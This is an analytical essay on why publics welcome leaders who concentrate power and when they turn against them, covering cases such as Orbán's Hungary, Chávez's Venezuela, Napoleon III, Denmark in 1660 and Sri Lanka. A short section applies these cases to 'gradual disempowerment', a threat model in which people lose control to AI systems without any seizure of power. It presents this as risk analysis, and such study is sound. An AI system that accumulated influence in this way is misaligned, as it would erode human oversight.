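# When publics turn against centralizers they once welcomed, and what this suggests about handing control to AI

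## Centralizers that people welcome, and what it means for support to turn

In April 2010, Hungarian voters gave Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its Christian Democratic ally 263 of the 386 seats in parliament, according to the official results in the election observers' report *Republic of Hungary Parliamentary Elections 11 April 2010* (OSCE/ODIHR, 2010). Orbán's governments used that two-thirds majority, and later ones, to change the constitution, redesign the electoral system and fill top posts in the courts, the prosecution service and the media regulator. In April 2026, a new party called Tisza beat Fidesz by 53.2 percent of the list vote to 38.6 and won 141 of 199 seats, according to *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), a report to the Council of Europe.

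Populations have often welcomed a leader or institution that gathered authority and promised prosperity in return. Some kept supporting it, but many others withdrew their support, sometimes while they could still act and sometimes long after they had lost the chance. Historians and political scientists have long asked why people agreed, what changed their minds and whether that change affected who held power. Researchers who worry about a slow transfer of control to artificial intelligence have begun to ask the same questions.

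### Terms

A *centralizer* is a leader, party, institution or firm that gathers decision-making power previously spread among many holders. That power may be formal, such as the right to appoint judges, or practical, such as control over the money and materials that newspapers need. *Trash-Talking Democracy* (Stokes, 2024) describes a practical example from Venezuela, where Hugo Chávez's government manipulated the exchange rate available to independent newspapers, which raised the price they paid for newsprint.

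A centralizer is *benevolent-seeming*, whatever its actual motives, when much of the population believes at the time that it is acting for their good. Stokes, a political scientist who studies elected leaders who weaken their own democracies, observes that many of them claim that only they can save the nation from catastrophe. Some believe this and others just find it useful to say, and she suspects that the difference has little effect on whether they succeed.

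A government has *performance legitimacy* when people accept it because it delivers results. People may also accept a government because it won a fair election or took office by some other recognized rule, and that acceptance can survive a year of poor results. The Loop's *Why autocrats' strategies of legitimation are worth studying*, an explainer on a political science blog, ties performance legitimacy to satisfying social and material needs. In *Claiming the right to rule*, Tannenberg, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked country experts how far governments in 183 countries, from 1900 to 2019, had justified their rule by performance, the person of the leader, legal procedure or ideology. Their ratings cover what governments claimed, not whether the population believed it, which is much harder to establish.

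Two more terms describe what happens to institutions. *Autocratization* is a substantial and sustained decline in a country's democratic qualities, from any starting point. Lührmann and Lindberg, who did much to establish the word, look for decline in practice, not just on paper, in *Keeping the Democratic Façade* (2018). They take their list of democratic qualities from the political theorist Robert Dahl: clean elections, freedom of association, universal suffrage, an elected executive, and free expression with alternative sources of information. A democracy can lose some of these and remain a democracy, or lose enough to become an autocracy. An autocracy can also lose the few it has, as Sudan did in 1989, when Omar al-Bashir's coup overthrew a regime that still held elections and established a closed dictatorship.

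*Democratic backsliding* is a narrower term for the step-by-step erosion of democratic institutions by an elected government. Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) defines it more broadly as "the state-led debilitation or elimination of the political institutions sustaining an existing democracy", which includes coups. Bermeo found that open-ended coups were declining, while "executive aggrandizement", in which elected leaders weaken the checks on themselves, was increasing. Lührmann and Lindberg object to the word because "sliding" suggests an accident, while politicians take these steps on purpose. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research center that rates the world's political systems, treats backsliding and autocratization as synonyms and counted nearly a quarter of the world's countries as backsliding in 2025.

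Neither term refers to public opinion. An unpopular junta and a popular president can both autocratize a country, but only the president is a welcomed centralizer.

A conqueror also centralizes authority, but by defeating the people who held it. The Allied powers that occupied Germany and Japan after 1945 ruled because they had won a war. Whatever good they did, neither country's voters had invited them. A coup without popular support also depends on soldiers. Some coups win a following, and those are harder to classify.

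It is even harder to distinguish a welcomed centralizer from an ordinary popular government that sometimes bends or breaks the rules. Barack Obama sidestepped Congress with executive orders, Franklin Roosevelt threatened to pack the Supreme Court and Helmut Kohl broke German campaign-finance law. Stokes lists all three and counts none as an eroder of democracy. By her test, leaders have gathered authority if they set out to reduce vertical and horizontal accountability and substantially succeed. Vertical accountability means that voters can assess their leaders and throw them out, which requires a working press and free civic groups. Horizontal accountability means that courts, legislatures and watchdogs can monitor the executive and block it when it breaks the law. (The older phrase *checks and balances* covers these bodies and the media together.) A leader who bends a rule but leaves both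 kinds of accountability intact is a normal politician. The test leaves a good deal to judgment, since "substantially" has no agreed threshold.

### Four events in one phrase

People who say a public "turned against" a leader usually treat four events as one, though each can happen without the next: the leader's rule harms people, people notice, they say so, and power changes hands.

People may not notice harm because it comes late, falls on someone else, or has no price. A law that lets the government pick the judges leaves most households no worse off in the year it passes. People also judge events against a *reference point*, a standard often shaped by recent experience, so they may never notice a decline that is slow enough. And they rely on others for news. Stokes recalls that while the Turkish government was attacking protesters during the Gezi Park uprising of 2013, CNN Turkey aired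 a documentary about penguins.

People who have noticed may still keep quiet. Economists and political scientists use the term *preference falsification* for when social or political pressure leads someone to state a view in public that they do not hold in private. The pressure is sometimes legal. *When Democracy Breaks* (Moss, Fung and Westad, 2024), a collection of eleven historical cases, describes how Southern states restricted speech critical of slavery in the decades before the American Civil War, until even a book suggesting that slavery held back the Southern economy counted as seditious. Critics who cannot speak safely may also leave. The Salvadoran newspaper El Faro moved its operations to Costa Rica after years of surveillance and harassment.

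Even open opposition from a majority does not remove anyone by itself. The public also needs a *lever*, a means of forcing a change, such as a counted vote, a strike, or a refusal to pay or obey. A lever can also fail. Gambia's voters defeated President Yahya Jammeh in 2016, but he refused to accept the result. Lührmann and Lindberg note that he went into exile only after neighboring countries intervened with troops.

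An *opinion turn* is a lasting fall from majority support to majority opposition. A *power reversal* is the removal of the centralizer or the return of the authority it had gathered. Removal counts even if a successor takes over the office and keeps the powers. Hispán raises this risk about Hungary's new government, which has a two-thirds majority of its own. Power can also change hands without an opinion turn, as when a foreign army removes the centralizer.

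### Evidence of what people thought

A free election is the best single record of support, but its results still need careful reading. OSCE/ODIHR found a generally level playing field in Hungary in 2010, so there is little reason to doubt that Fidesz's 2.7 million list votes were sincere. Fidesz won 53 percent of the list vote and 68 percent of the seats, but only about a third of registered voters chose its list. Seat shares can therefore make support look much broader than it was. An unfair contest also biases the vote count, though the direction of the bias is often clear. Hispán reports that Hungarian public television portrayed Tisza predominantly negatively in 2026, so the party's vote more likely understated its support than overstated it.

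Plebiscites are weaker evidence of public support because the government usually words the question, wants one answer and offers no rival to vote for. In Germany's August 1934 plebiscite, official figures showed about 90 percent approval for Adolf Hitler, a year after his government had banned every other party.

Opinion polls can track changes in support month by month, and they predicted the Hungarian result of 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Elections in Hungary fall again short of international standards say election observers*. They work less well where a frank answer might be dangerous. *The Puzzle of Authoritarian Legitimacy* (Nathan, 2020) uses surveys to compare support for regimes across countries, but a considerable number of cases are missing in some of them. People who skip a question about the government may be the ones with a grievance, so the remaining answers may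 overstate support.

Turnout is a poor measure of enthusiasm, because people may stay home out of despair, out of contentment, or because the weather is good. Between the two rounds of Hungary's 2010 election, it fell from 64 percent to 47. IRI's *Hungary Post-Election Watch* (2010), from an American organization that promotes democracy abroad, attributed the low figure to fine spring weather and the fact that the winner was already certain.

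Historians use diaries and police informers' reports to study the public mood in the years before polling and in dictatorships that did not allow it. Diarists are candid, but they are few and tend to be better educated than their neighbors. Police reports cover many more people, but their writers had superiors to please, and some had an interest in finding discontent because it made their work look necessary.

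All of these sources show only when a change of mind became visible, and most people will have changed their minds before then. The date they give for a turn in opinion is therefore usually the latest it could have happened.

### The cases

This comparison includes cases in which the centralizer had wide support at the start, promised material improvement, and actually took over decisions that had been divided among several people or institutions. Cases qualify whether or not support later collapsed. Moss and colleagues study eleven breakdowns of democracy. This is a sound way to learn what breakdowns have in common, but it can't show how often the same strains do no lasting damage. *Democracy in Trouble*, a short comparative study, avoids the problem by pairing five democracies that survived an incumbent's attack with similar ones that did not. The main cases here also include countries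 where support held. Because they were hand-picked, they can help trace how events unfolded but can't show how often support collapses.

| Case | Welcome | Opinion turn | Power reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens, oligarchic regime | 411 BCE | By 410 BCE | 410 BCE, briefly; lasting from 403 BCE |
| Germany, Adolf Hitler | 1933 | No free vote to date it by | 1945, by foreign armies |
| India, Indira Gandhi | 1971 | By March 1977 | March 1977 |
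| Venezuela, Hugo Chávez, then Nicolás Maduro | 1998 | By December 2015 | None by 2024 |
| Russia, Vladimir Putin | 2000 | None that votes or polls can reliably show | None by 2024 |
| Hungary, Viktor Orbán | 2010 | By April 2026 | May 2026 |
| Poland, Law and Justice party | 2015 | By October 2023 | December 2023 (government only) |
| El Salvador, Nayib Bukele | 2019 | None by 2024 | None by 2024 |

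Several of these cases fit the definitions imperfectly. Hitler's party won a plurality in November 1932 but never won a majority in a free election. Indira Gandhi's Congress party swept parliament in 1971 on a promise to abolish poverty, with about 44 percent of the vote, and Law and Justice took power in Poland with less than 38 percent. Neither had a voting majority to lose, so for India and Poland the date in the third column marks an election that the centralizer lost. Gandhi returned to office in 1980, so the Indian turn was real but did not last. Athens fits least well. Its citizens voted to end their democracy after a military disaster in Sicily, when they were thinking more about surviving the war than about prosperity, and Moss and colleagues leave open whether the oligarchs had convinced them or frightened them.

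The dates when publics welcomed centralizers are also imprecise. Moss and colleagues find a long period of erosion before almost every sudden collapse, though scholars often separate sudden breakdowns from slow ones. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Germany had been governed by presidential emergency decree since 1930. Slow breakdowns are even harder to date. Lührmann and Lindberg point out that when a government keeps holding elections but gradually makes them meaningless, it becomes difficult to say when democracy ended.

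As for the last column, Moss and colleagues regard Athens and India as the clearest examples among their cases of democracies that rebuilt themselves, whereas Germany's returned only after an outside power defeated the country in war. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) has a separate category, the *U-turn*, for a recovery that closely follows an episode of autocratization and is linked to it. India's recovery in 1977 fits this description.

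### Gradual disempowerment

The comparison with AI is prompted by a possibility that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone seizing power. Firms, ministries and households gradually replace people with AI systems that do the job better or more cheaply, each for reasons that make sense at the time. As institutions come to need less human work, they have less reason to serve human interests, and people have less bargaining power. The paper considers the obvious objection that humans would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and its answer is "Not necessarily." The objection assumes that people would recognize a slow loss as a loss, would say so, and would still be able to stop it by then. Past centralizers offer some evidence on each of these assumptions,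 though all of them still needed people to work, pay taxes and obey.

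## Why people agree to concentrate power

Few people choose autocracy when it is offered openly. *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2023) asked people in Brazil, France and the United States to choose between imaginary societies that differed in income, political institutions and other features. An overwhelming majority put democratic institutions ahead of everything else, though each country had a minority with authoritarian preferences.

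Voters have repeatedly approved constitutions that moved power from legislatures and courts to a president. Venezuela's passed with 72 percent of the vote in 1999, Ecuador's with 64 percent in 2008 and Bolivia's with 61 percent in 2009. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2011), in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, argue that a majority that votes this way may be judging its own interests correctly. James Madison, who helped design the American system of divided powers, argued in 1788 that elections alone could not control a government and that citizens also needed "auxiliary precautions". On his view, a majority that votes those precautions away has misjudged its interests.

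### When checks make a president cheap to bribe

The model has a poor majority, a rich minority, a president and a legislature. Voters first decide in a referendum whether the constitution will include checks, and then elect the politicians. The poor want the government to tax incomes and give them the money. They elect a president from their own ranks, who cares about them somewhat but also wants money for himself. Economists call the money a politician takes for himself a *rent*.

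Without checks, the president taxes as much as he can, keeps part of the revenue and gives the rest to the poor. With checks, the legislature can take away whatever he keeps, so he keeps nothing and all the revenue goes to the poor. The poor would therefore always vote for checks if the rich could never organize. But the rich may organize and offer the president a bribe to redistribute less.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that taxes raise 100, and that the president's satisfaction is the square root of the money he gets plus a tenth of the money the poor get. Without checks, he does best by keeping 25 and giving the poor 75, for a satisfaction of 5 + 7.5 = 12.5. With checks, he keeps nothing, the poor get 100, and his satisfaction falls to 10. The rich can now offer him 25 if he passes only 50 to the poor. His satisfaction would still be 5 + 5 = 10, so any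 slightly larger offer would make him better off accepting. The rich keep the remaining 25.

The rich would lose money by bribing a president who faces no checks. He already has 25, so another unit of money means less to him. To get him to move 25 from the poor to the rich, the rich would have to pay him 31.25, which is more than they would gain.

| Constitution | President gets | Poor get | Rich get |
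|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| Checks, rich not organized | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Checks, rich organized | 25 (as a bribe) | 50 | 25 |

The choice therefore depends on how likely the rich are to organize. If the chance is 20 percent, the poor can expect 90 with checks, so they should keep them. If it is 80 percent, they can expect only 60, so they do better with a president who takes 25 for himself and leaves them 75, but can't be bought. In this example, the two options are equally good at 50 percent. When the president cares little about the poor, the bribe eliminates all redistribution, and the majority gives up checks whenever the chance of bribery exceeds the share of revenue that an unchecked president would keep.

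The model predicts that voters will be more willing to remove checks where there is more to redistribute, as in countries with oil. An extended version predicts the same where incomes are more unequal. The model also predicts that the rich can hurt themselves by becoming too good at bribery, because past a certain point the majority abolishes the institutions through which the rich exert influence.

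Stokes has found some support for the prediction about inequality. In *Susan Stokes on Democratic Backsliders* (2025), an episode of the podcast Democracy Paradox, she said that income inequality predicted democratic backsliding more strongly and consistently than national wealth did, while the age of a democracy did not matter. But unequal countries differ from equal ones in many other ways, and inequality could also lead to backsliding by making politics more bitter.

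### What happened in the Andes

Ecuador fits the model most closely. Abdalá Bucaram won the presidency in 1996 by promising redistribution, then cut spending, and street protests drove him out within a year. The next elected president, Jamil Mahuad, fell in a coup in 2000 after a bank bailout that many people saw as a gift to financiers. His elected successor also abandoned a left-wing program, and an uprising removed him in 2005. Rafael Correa campaigned the following year against a country "kidnapped" by its elites. "We won the elections, but not power," he told his supporters, and he said the banks, the old parties and the media held it. In 2007, 82 percent of voters agreed to call a constitutional convention. Correa's party won 80 of its 130 seats, and the convention's first act was to dissolve the sitting congress.

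Venezuela's two main parties had shared power under a pact since 1958. Carlos Andrés Pérez won the presidency, then carried out free-market reforms that contradicted his platform. Hugo Chávez later promised to break an oligarchy, and won a constitution with a single legislative chamber and repeated grants of power to rule by decree. Venezuelans who later wanted that power back found it far harder to recover than to grant. In Bolivia, Evo Morales made a similar case after a popular revolt drove out a president in 2003. The share of Bolivians satisfied with their democracy rose from 24 percent in 2005 to 50 percent in 2009, the year they approved a constitution that weakened checks on power.

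These histories show that voters had reason to fear that the next president would also change sides, but not that voters followed the reasoning in the model. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that the presidents never explicitly argued in their speeches that checks make a president cheaper to buy. A voter who simply hated the old parties would have voted the same way.

A 2008 survey in 18 Latin American countries asked whether there could ever be sufficient grounds for a president to shut down congress, and a quarter of respondents thought so. Five of the countries had removed major legislative checks on their presidents: Bolivia, Ecuador, Nicaragua, Peru and Venezuela. Support for closing congress among the poorer four-fifths of the population, relative to the richest fifth, was 6.3 percentage points higher in those five countries than in the others. Among people who most wanted the government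 to reduce inequality, relative to those who least wanted it to, support was 11.9 points higher in the five countries.

The pattern fits the model, but the test is weak. It treats the removal of checks as a sign that the rich had captured politics, so it assumes the link it is meant to test. The belief that a dominant class was the main obstacle to progress was also more common in the other countries than in these five, the opposite of what one would expect if the model were right. The later version, Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013), presents only the country cases as evidence.

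### Where the bargain breaks down

Voters in the model always keep the checks if the rich cannot bribe politicians or if honest courts catch every bribe. If the courts catch half, an 80 percent chance of bribery falls to 40 percent, which in the example above is enough for voters to keep the checks. Removing the checks also would not help the poor if the president cared only about money, because he would keep all of it. So the argument applies to countries with weak institutions and a leader who actually redistributes. It explains little about support for a centralizer whose appeal rests on national identity or public order.

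The model also covers only one round of politics, so voters never have to consider whether they can remove the president later. Gratton and Lee's model, in which support depends on results, belongs to a newer group that addresses such questions. Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024) note in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* that this newer work has moved away from class conflict, perhaps because support for democracy varies so much within each class. They describe a model by Luo and Przeworski in which voters care only about getting good policies. A popular leader tilts elections a little further in his favor each time, and voters see this but still support him because they expect any replacement to be worse. Each decision is sensible, but the leader can end up almost impossible to vote out.

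### Fear, disillusion and distrust

People may also give up checks on power because they are afraid. Courts and parliaments take time, and in a war or a crime wave delay can look more dangerous than a powerful ruler. Economic hardship by itself explains less than people often assume. *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding* (2024) looks at twelve recent cases and finds that democracy's failure to deliver economically partly explains why voters abandoned it in some of them, but explains little in others.

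A voter who believes that the courts and the election authority are already corrupt will see little to lose when a president takes them over. *Building Tolerance for Backsliding by Trash-Talking Democracy* (2025), a study of Mexico, argues that leaders can deliberately encourage this belief. Andrés Manuel López Obrador, Mexico's president from 2018 to 2024, harshly attacked the national election agency. In survey experiments, *Restoring institutional confidence in backsliding democracies* found that these attacks could lower public confidence in the agency. Rebuttals from organizations that Mexicans saw as nonpartisan restored that confidence, even among the president's own supporters.

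Stokes, who has studied Mexico, stresses that leaders who concentrate power attack particular institutions while still calling themselves democrats, which makes it harder for voters to see what is happening. López Obrador complained for years about unelected judges, and Mexico then began to elect its federal judges. Very few people voted, and Stokes says party loyalty was many winners' only qualification.

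This affects whether consent is informed. Ecuadorians who thought their parties had betrayed them could cite three failed presidencies, while Mexicans who lost confidence in the election agency after hearing a speech had much less evidence. The experiments show that words can change confidence, though changing a survey answer is a much smaller step than voting to abolish an institution.

Distrust of the other side can lead even people who value democracy to give up checks on power. *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* (Braley, Lenz and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a prisoners' dilemma, in which both sides would gain from cooperating but each expects the other to cheat. Voters who think their opponents are about to rig the next election may want their own party to rig it first.

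MIT News' *Facing up to democratic distrust* describes a survey that asked 1,973 Americans about seven undemocratic actions, such as cutting the number of polling stations or banning rallies. On average, Democrats thought Republicans would be willing to take 5.0 of the seven actions and said they would take 1.5 themselves. Republicans put Democrats at 5.2 and themselves at 1.2. People who thought worse of their opponents were also more willing to break the rules themselves.

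In a second study, of 2,545 people, the team then told some participants what the other side had answered. These participants rated their opponents' willingness to subvert democracy at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.64 among people who received no correction. They also became less willing to break democratic norms themselves and less likely to choose a hypothetical candidate who would. A much larger trial, with 32,059 people, repeated the result, and the correction reduced anti-democratic attitudes more than any other finalist intervention.

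The team assigned the correction at random, so the experiment gives good evidence that fear of opponents is one cause of tolerance for rule-breaking. It doesn't show how much that fear matters in a real election, where nobody corrects voters' beliefs and party leaders work hard to inflame them. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* also links misjudging opponents to anti-democratic views, though plain hostility between parties could explain part of the connection. Bor and Mazepus tested whether people accept an attack on democracy more readily when a politician justifies it in democratic language. They found that the justification had little effect and that party loyalty mattered far more. Even in a follow-up study in Poland that urged people to pay attention to the justification, its effect was small and came mainly from the politician's own supporters.

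All of these explanations except the Acemoglu model describe voters who put up with a loss of checks to get or avoid something else. In the Acemoglu model, voters want the checks gone. Real voters may not know whether they want the checks gone or are only tolerating their loss. Stokes imagines a supporter of Morales who dislikes his attacks on the courts but values his social programs and expects the old right to take them away.

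### France votes yes three times

Consent means more when people know what they are giving up and can safely refuse. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, a nephew of the first Napoleon, asked French voters for consent in 1851, 1852 and 1870, and each time they gave it by a huge margin.

Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte had popular support before he had any power to coerce. In December 1848 he won a contested presidential election with about 5.4 million of 7.4 million votes. He had written a pamphlet on ending poverty, and voters associated his name with order and glory. But the constitution barred him from a second consecutive term, and the National Assembly failed to change it. Macmillan's *France's Second Republic*, a textbook account, describes how he illegally dismissed the Assembly on December 2, 1851, and used the army to crush resistance.

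Later that month he asked the people for the power to write a new constitution. They agreed by 7.5 million votes to 640,000, according to *Les élections législatives sous le Second Empire* (2022), in the French history magazine *Napoléon III*. Voters could not have read the constitution, because his commission had not yet written it. Much of the country was under martial law, the government had silenced the opposition press, and the authorities arrested or prosecuted some 26,000 opponents in the weeks around the vote. Even a majority of no votes would not have brought back the Assembly.

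Soldiers were only part of the reason for the result. In 1850 the Assembly had taken the vote away from about three million men, most of them poor, and Louis-Napoléon restored it on the day of the coup. This gave poor men a reason to prefer one ruler to an elected body that had shut them out, much like the bargain Acemoglu and colleagues describe. Given his victory in 1848, he might well have won a free vote in 1851, though surely not with 92 percent.

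In the autumn of 1852, Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte toured France and promised peace, railways, canals and harbors. That November, about 7.8 million voters approved a hereditary empire and 250,000 voted against it. He became Napoleon III, and his official style was emperor "by the grace of God and the national will", according to Archontology, a reference site on officeholders.

By May 1870, when Napoleon III held his third plebiscite, France had built much of its railway network and he had loosened his control over the press and parliament. The ballot asked voters to approve these liberal reforms and a revised constitution together, so republicans who liked the reforms had to either endorse the emperor or vote against the reforms. He won more than four-fifths of the vote, with about 7.35 million yes votes and a little over 1.5 million no votes, but lost in Paris. This is the most informative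 of his three plebiscites because the opposition had far more freedom to campaign than in 1851.

In July 1870 Napoleon III went to war with Prussia. On September 2 he surrendered at Sedan with an army, and two days later republicans in Paris proclaimed a republic. Hardly anyone fought to save the empire, although millions had approved the emperor in a plebiscite less than four months earlier. There had been no lasting turn in opinion that a vote could have recorded, but people who were willing to approve him while he was in power were not necessarily willing to defend him once he had lost it.

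### Denmark gives its king everything

Before 1660, the nobles in Denmark's council of the realm elected each king and made him sign a coronation charter that limited his powers, as Koefoed and Jensen explain. That year, with the country in ruins after wars with Sweden, Frederick III called an assembly in Copenhagen to approve new taxes. The nobles, clergy and townspeople who attended represented about a third of the population, and the farmers who made up the rest were not invited, according to RKD's *Gerson Digital*, a Dutch art-historical reference work.

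The clergy and townspeople wanted the nobles to give up their tax privileges. They put pressure on the nobles by backing a plan to make the throne hereditary, which would end the nobles' power to bargain with each new king. The nobles controlled the coronation charter that limited the king's power, so the other two estates had little reason to defend it.

The nobles resisted until the king threatened force. *Den militære komponent i statsomvæltningen 1660*, a Danish study of the army's role, describes how the authorities stopped people from leaving Copenhagen and secretly put the commanders of provincial garrisons on high alert. Those steps broke the resistance of the council and nobles.

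The National Museum of Denmark's *Absolute monarchy (1660-1848)* calls Denmark's change to absolute monarchy in 1660 a coup, while Aarhus University calls it an agreement between the king and the estates. Both descriptions are defensible, because the clergy and townspeople helped to start the process, the nobles gave in under threat, and two-thirds of Danes had no say.

Even the willing estates did not know exactly what they were agreeing to. When they swore loyalty to Frederick on October 18, 1660, he promised to establish a "form and manner" of government. *Enevoldsarveregeringsakten og Kongeloven*, a study of the constitutional question in those years, reports that historians have usually understood this as a promise to replace the old charter. In January 1661 the king had the estates sign an act that made his rule absolute as well as hereditary. According to danmarkshistorien.dk's *The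 introduction and consolidation of absolute monarchy*, the King's Code of 1665 then shut the nobles, clergy and townspeople out of power in any representative body. The clergy and townspeople had used the assembly to weaken the nobles, but they had also given up the assembly itself.

Absolute monarchy lasted 188 years, for most of which nobody alive had agreed to it. A peaceful revolution ended it in 1848, and a new constitution followed in 1849.

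## Support that depends on results, and when it runs out

Unlike Frederick III of Denmark, who had to win his subjects' consent only once, elected centralizers must win it again every few years, often with little to offer except what they have delivered since the last vote. In *The Third Wave* (1991), a history of the democratic transitions of the 1970s and 1980s, the American political scientist Samuel Huntington explained why this is a weak position. When results are bad, voters in a democracy can vote out the government and keep the system, but people who accept a regime only for its results have little reason to keep the government or the system.

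### How performance legitimacy wears out

Voters judge governments mostly on recent results. Andrew Healy and Gabriel Lenz found in 2014 that Americans intended to judge presidents on their whole term but gave far more weight to the economy in the election year, largely because recent conditions were easier to observe. When they gave people growth figures for the whole term, most of this bias went away. A government may therefore get little credit for ten good years if the eleventh is bad.

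Governments also lose support when nothing in particular goes wrong. Peter Nannestad and Martin Paldam studied elections in established democracies and estimated the average loss at a little over 2 percent of the vote per term. Researchers call this the *cost of ruling*. One explanation is that people resent a loss more than they appreciate an equal gain, so a government that causes equal gains and losses still loses support. Another is that a winning party has usually made more promises to more groups than it can keep.

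Some centralizers delay this loss of support for years. Fidesz lost about eight points between 2010 and 2014, then rose to 49 percent of the list vote in 2018 and 54 percent in 2022, four years before its defeat. Poland's Law and Justice gained about six points in its first term. Both parties controlled public television while in office, which may have helped.

A government can lose as much support in the months after a sudden shock as it would over decades of ordinary rule. Suharto ruled Indonesia for more than 30 years as its "Father of Development". In 1998 the economy shrank by about 13 percent, and he resigned that May amid riots and student protests.

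Support also depends on who suffers. During India's emergency of 1975 to 1977, Indira Gandhi's government jailed opponents and censored the press. It also sterilized more than eight million people in a single year, many of them under pressure, and pushed hardest in poor northern states that had long voted for her Congress party. In the 1977 election, Congress lost every seat in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, the two largest of those states. It did far better in the south, which had been under the same emergency but had seen less of the sterilization campaign. The regions differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

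Huntington added that success can also weaken such a regime, because the need it met disappears. Military governments in Argentina and Uruguay justified their rule in the 1970s by pointing to the fight against left-wing guerrillas. Once they had won, people had less reason to put up with military rule. Growth can also weaken a regime by creating a larger educated middle class that wants a say in government. In South Korea, mass protests won direct presidential elections in 1987, after two decades of very fast growth.

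### Why voters may keep a government too long

Voters may keep a centralizing government after they no longer need it, and Gratton and Lee (2024) explain why in *Liberty, Security, and Accountability*. In their model, a liberal government respects the limits in the constitution, while an illiberal one wins elections but ignores those limits, and so offers more security and less liberty. They compare voters to a business owner who hires a manager. The manager copes with upheaval better than the owner could, but also controls what the owner hears about whether the upheaval is over, so the owner can find out only by firing the manager.

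In each period there may be a crisis that only an illiberal government can handle. Voters receive some news about whether there is one and then elect a government. Under a liberal government, the news comes uncensored from the press and officials and is usually right. An illiberal government decides how much of the news reaches voters. Voters know that it censors, but they don't know what they would otherwise have heard.

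They choose the illiberal government when

μS ≥ L + δA

Here μ is how likely they think a crisis is, S is how much it would hurt them under a liberal government, and L is the value of liberty. A is the *accountability cost*, what voters lose by having worse information, and δ discounts it because that loss comes later.

An example with invented numbers shows how voters can get stuck. Suppose that a crisis comes in half of all years and does 100 units of harm, that free media are right four times in five, and that voters value a year of liberty at 30 units. Voters then expect 80 units of harm under a liberal government when the media warn of a crisis, 20 when the media report calm, and 50 when they hear nothing useful. With free information, they would elect an illiberal government after every warning and dismiss it at the first report of calm.

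But once in office, that government can suppress all the news. Voters then weigh an expected loss of 50 against liberty worth 30. If they value next year at 90 percent of this year, regaining free information is worth about another 8, for a total of 38, which is still less than 50. So they reelect the government every time, although informed voters would dismiss it in half of all years.

If liberty is worth 50, total censorship fails, because voters who get no news would rather have a liberal government and a free press. So the illiberal government has to let some good news through. Its best policy is to report every crisis and disguise a little over half of the calm years as crises. It then lasts about four years on average, compared with two if voters were fully informed.

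| Value of a year of liberty | Choice with free information | Outcome with censorship |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Always illiberal | Always illiberal |
| 20 to 36.5 | Alternate | Illiberal forever after the first warning |
| 36.5 to 80 | Alternate | Alternate, but illiberal governments stay too long |
| Above 80 | Always liberal | Always liberal |

Gratton and Lee conclude from this model that stronger checks slow the move to autocracy but may make voters more likely to begin it. Limits that protect liberty also slow a liberal government down in a crisis, so a constitution that restricts the government too tightly drives frightened voters to someone who promises to ignore the constitution. Checks against a complete takeover can also make voters more willing to elect an illiberal government. Suppose that such a government has some chance each year of abolishing elections, or of provoking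 a conflict so serious that voters never again dare to choose a liberal government. If that chance is high, voters won't take the risk even in a bad crisis. If strong checks reduce it to 1 percent a year, voters may feel safe enough to elect an illiberal government in one crisis, dismiss it, and elect another in the next. After about 69 years of such governments in total, the chance that one of them has ended democracy reaches one half.

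This argument requires voters to have a reasonable idea of the risk, and those who trust a leader may underestimate it. The evidence for the argument about limits on government is also indirect. Using a survey of about 45,000 people in democracies, Gratton and Lee found that those who feared terrorism or losing their job were more likely to favor a strong leader who need not bother with parliament and elections, but only in countries with the tightest constraints on the executive. Gratton and Lee do not claim that this proves a causal link, and such countries differ from the rest in many other ways.

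The model also assumes that illiberal governments do provide security. Voters remove them only when they learn that the danger has passed, much as Huntington described. In the extended version, a government can stir up a threat to seem necessary, but neither version covers a government whose own mistakes cause a crisis it cannot handle.

### Sri Lanka, 2019 to 2022

Gotabaya Rajapaksa ran Sri Lanka's defense ministry under his brother, President Mahinda Rajapaksa, when the army won the civil war in 2009. On Easter Sunday 2019, Islamist suicide bombers killed more than 250 people. That November, Gotabaya ran for president on security and competent government, with a manifesto called *Vistas of Prosperity and Splendour*, and won 52 percent of the vote to Sajith Premadasa's 42. In August 2020, his family's party won 59 percent of the vote and 145 of the 225 seats in parliament.

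Two months later parliament passed the Twentieth Amendment by 156 votes to 65, which reversed much of a 2015 reform. The president could again choose senior judges and the members of the election and police commissions, after consulting a council that had no power to stop him. He could also dissolve parliament halfway through its term. If this cost him support, the damage did not last. The Institute for Health Policy, a research center in Colombo, put his net favorability at +50 in August and September 2021, almost a year later. (Net favorability is the share of people with a favorable opinion minus the share with an unfavorable one.)

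By then he had made the decisions that ruined him. Within weeks of taking office, his government cut value-added tax from 15 to 8 percent and scrapped several other taxes. Revenue fell from almost 13 percent of GDP in 2019 to about 9 percent in 2020, partly because of the pandemic. Foreign investors stopped lending, but the government put off asking the International Monetary Fund for help and kept repaying its debts out of its reserves, which shrank from $7.6 billion at the end of 2019 to less than $2 billion by March 2022. In April the government stopped payments on most of its foreign debt.

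In the spring of 2021 Rajapaksa also banned imports of chemical fertilizer to make the country's farming organic. Production dropped by 50 percent, according to Gallup, and by the time he gave up the policy the government could no longer afford to import fertilizer. The ban hurt rice farmers in the Sinhala countryside, where he had won many of his votes.

Another pollster, Verité Research, in *Mood of the Nation* (2022), asked whether people approved of the government as a whole.

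| Date | President's net favorability | Approval of the government |
|---|---|---|
| August–September 2021 | +50 | |
| Late 2021 to early 2022 | +10 to +30 | |
| January 2022 | | 10% |
| April 2022 | −80 | |
| May 2022 | −76 | |
| June 2022 | | 3% |
| November 2022 | −51 | |
| April 2023 | −94 | |

The two series are hard to reconcile in January 2022, when only a tenth of the public approved of the government but most people still seemed to like its president. People may have blamed his ministers, or one of the polls may have been badly wrong. Either way, his personal rating collapsed within about three months. The last figure, reported by Daily FT, comes from only 139 interviews, but it leaves little doubt that the public's turn against him lasted.

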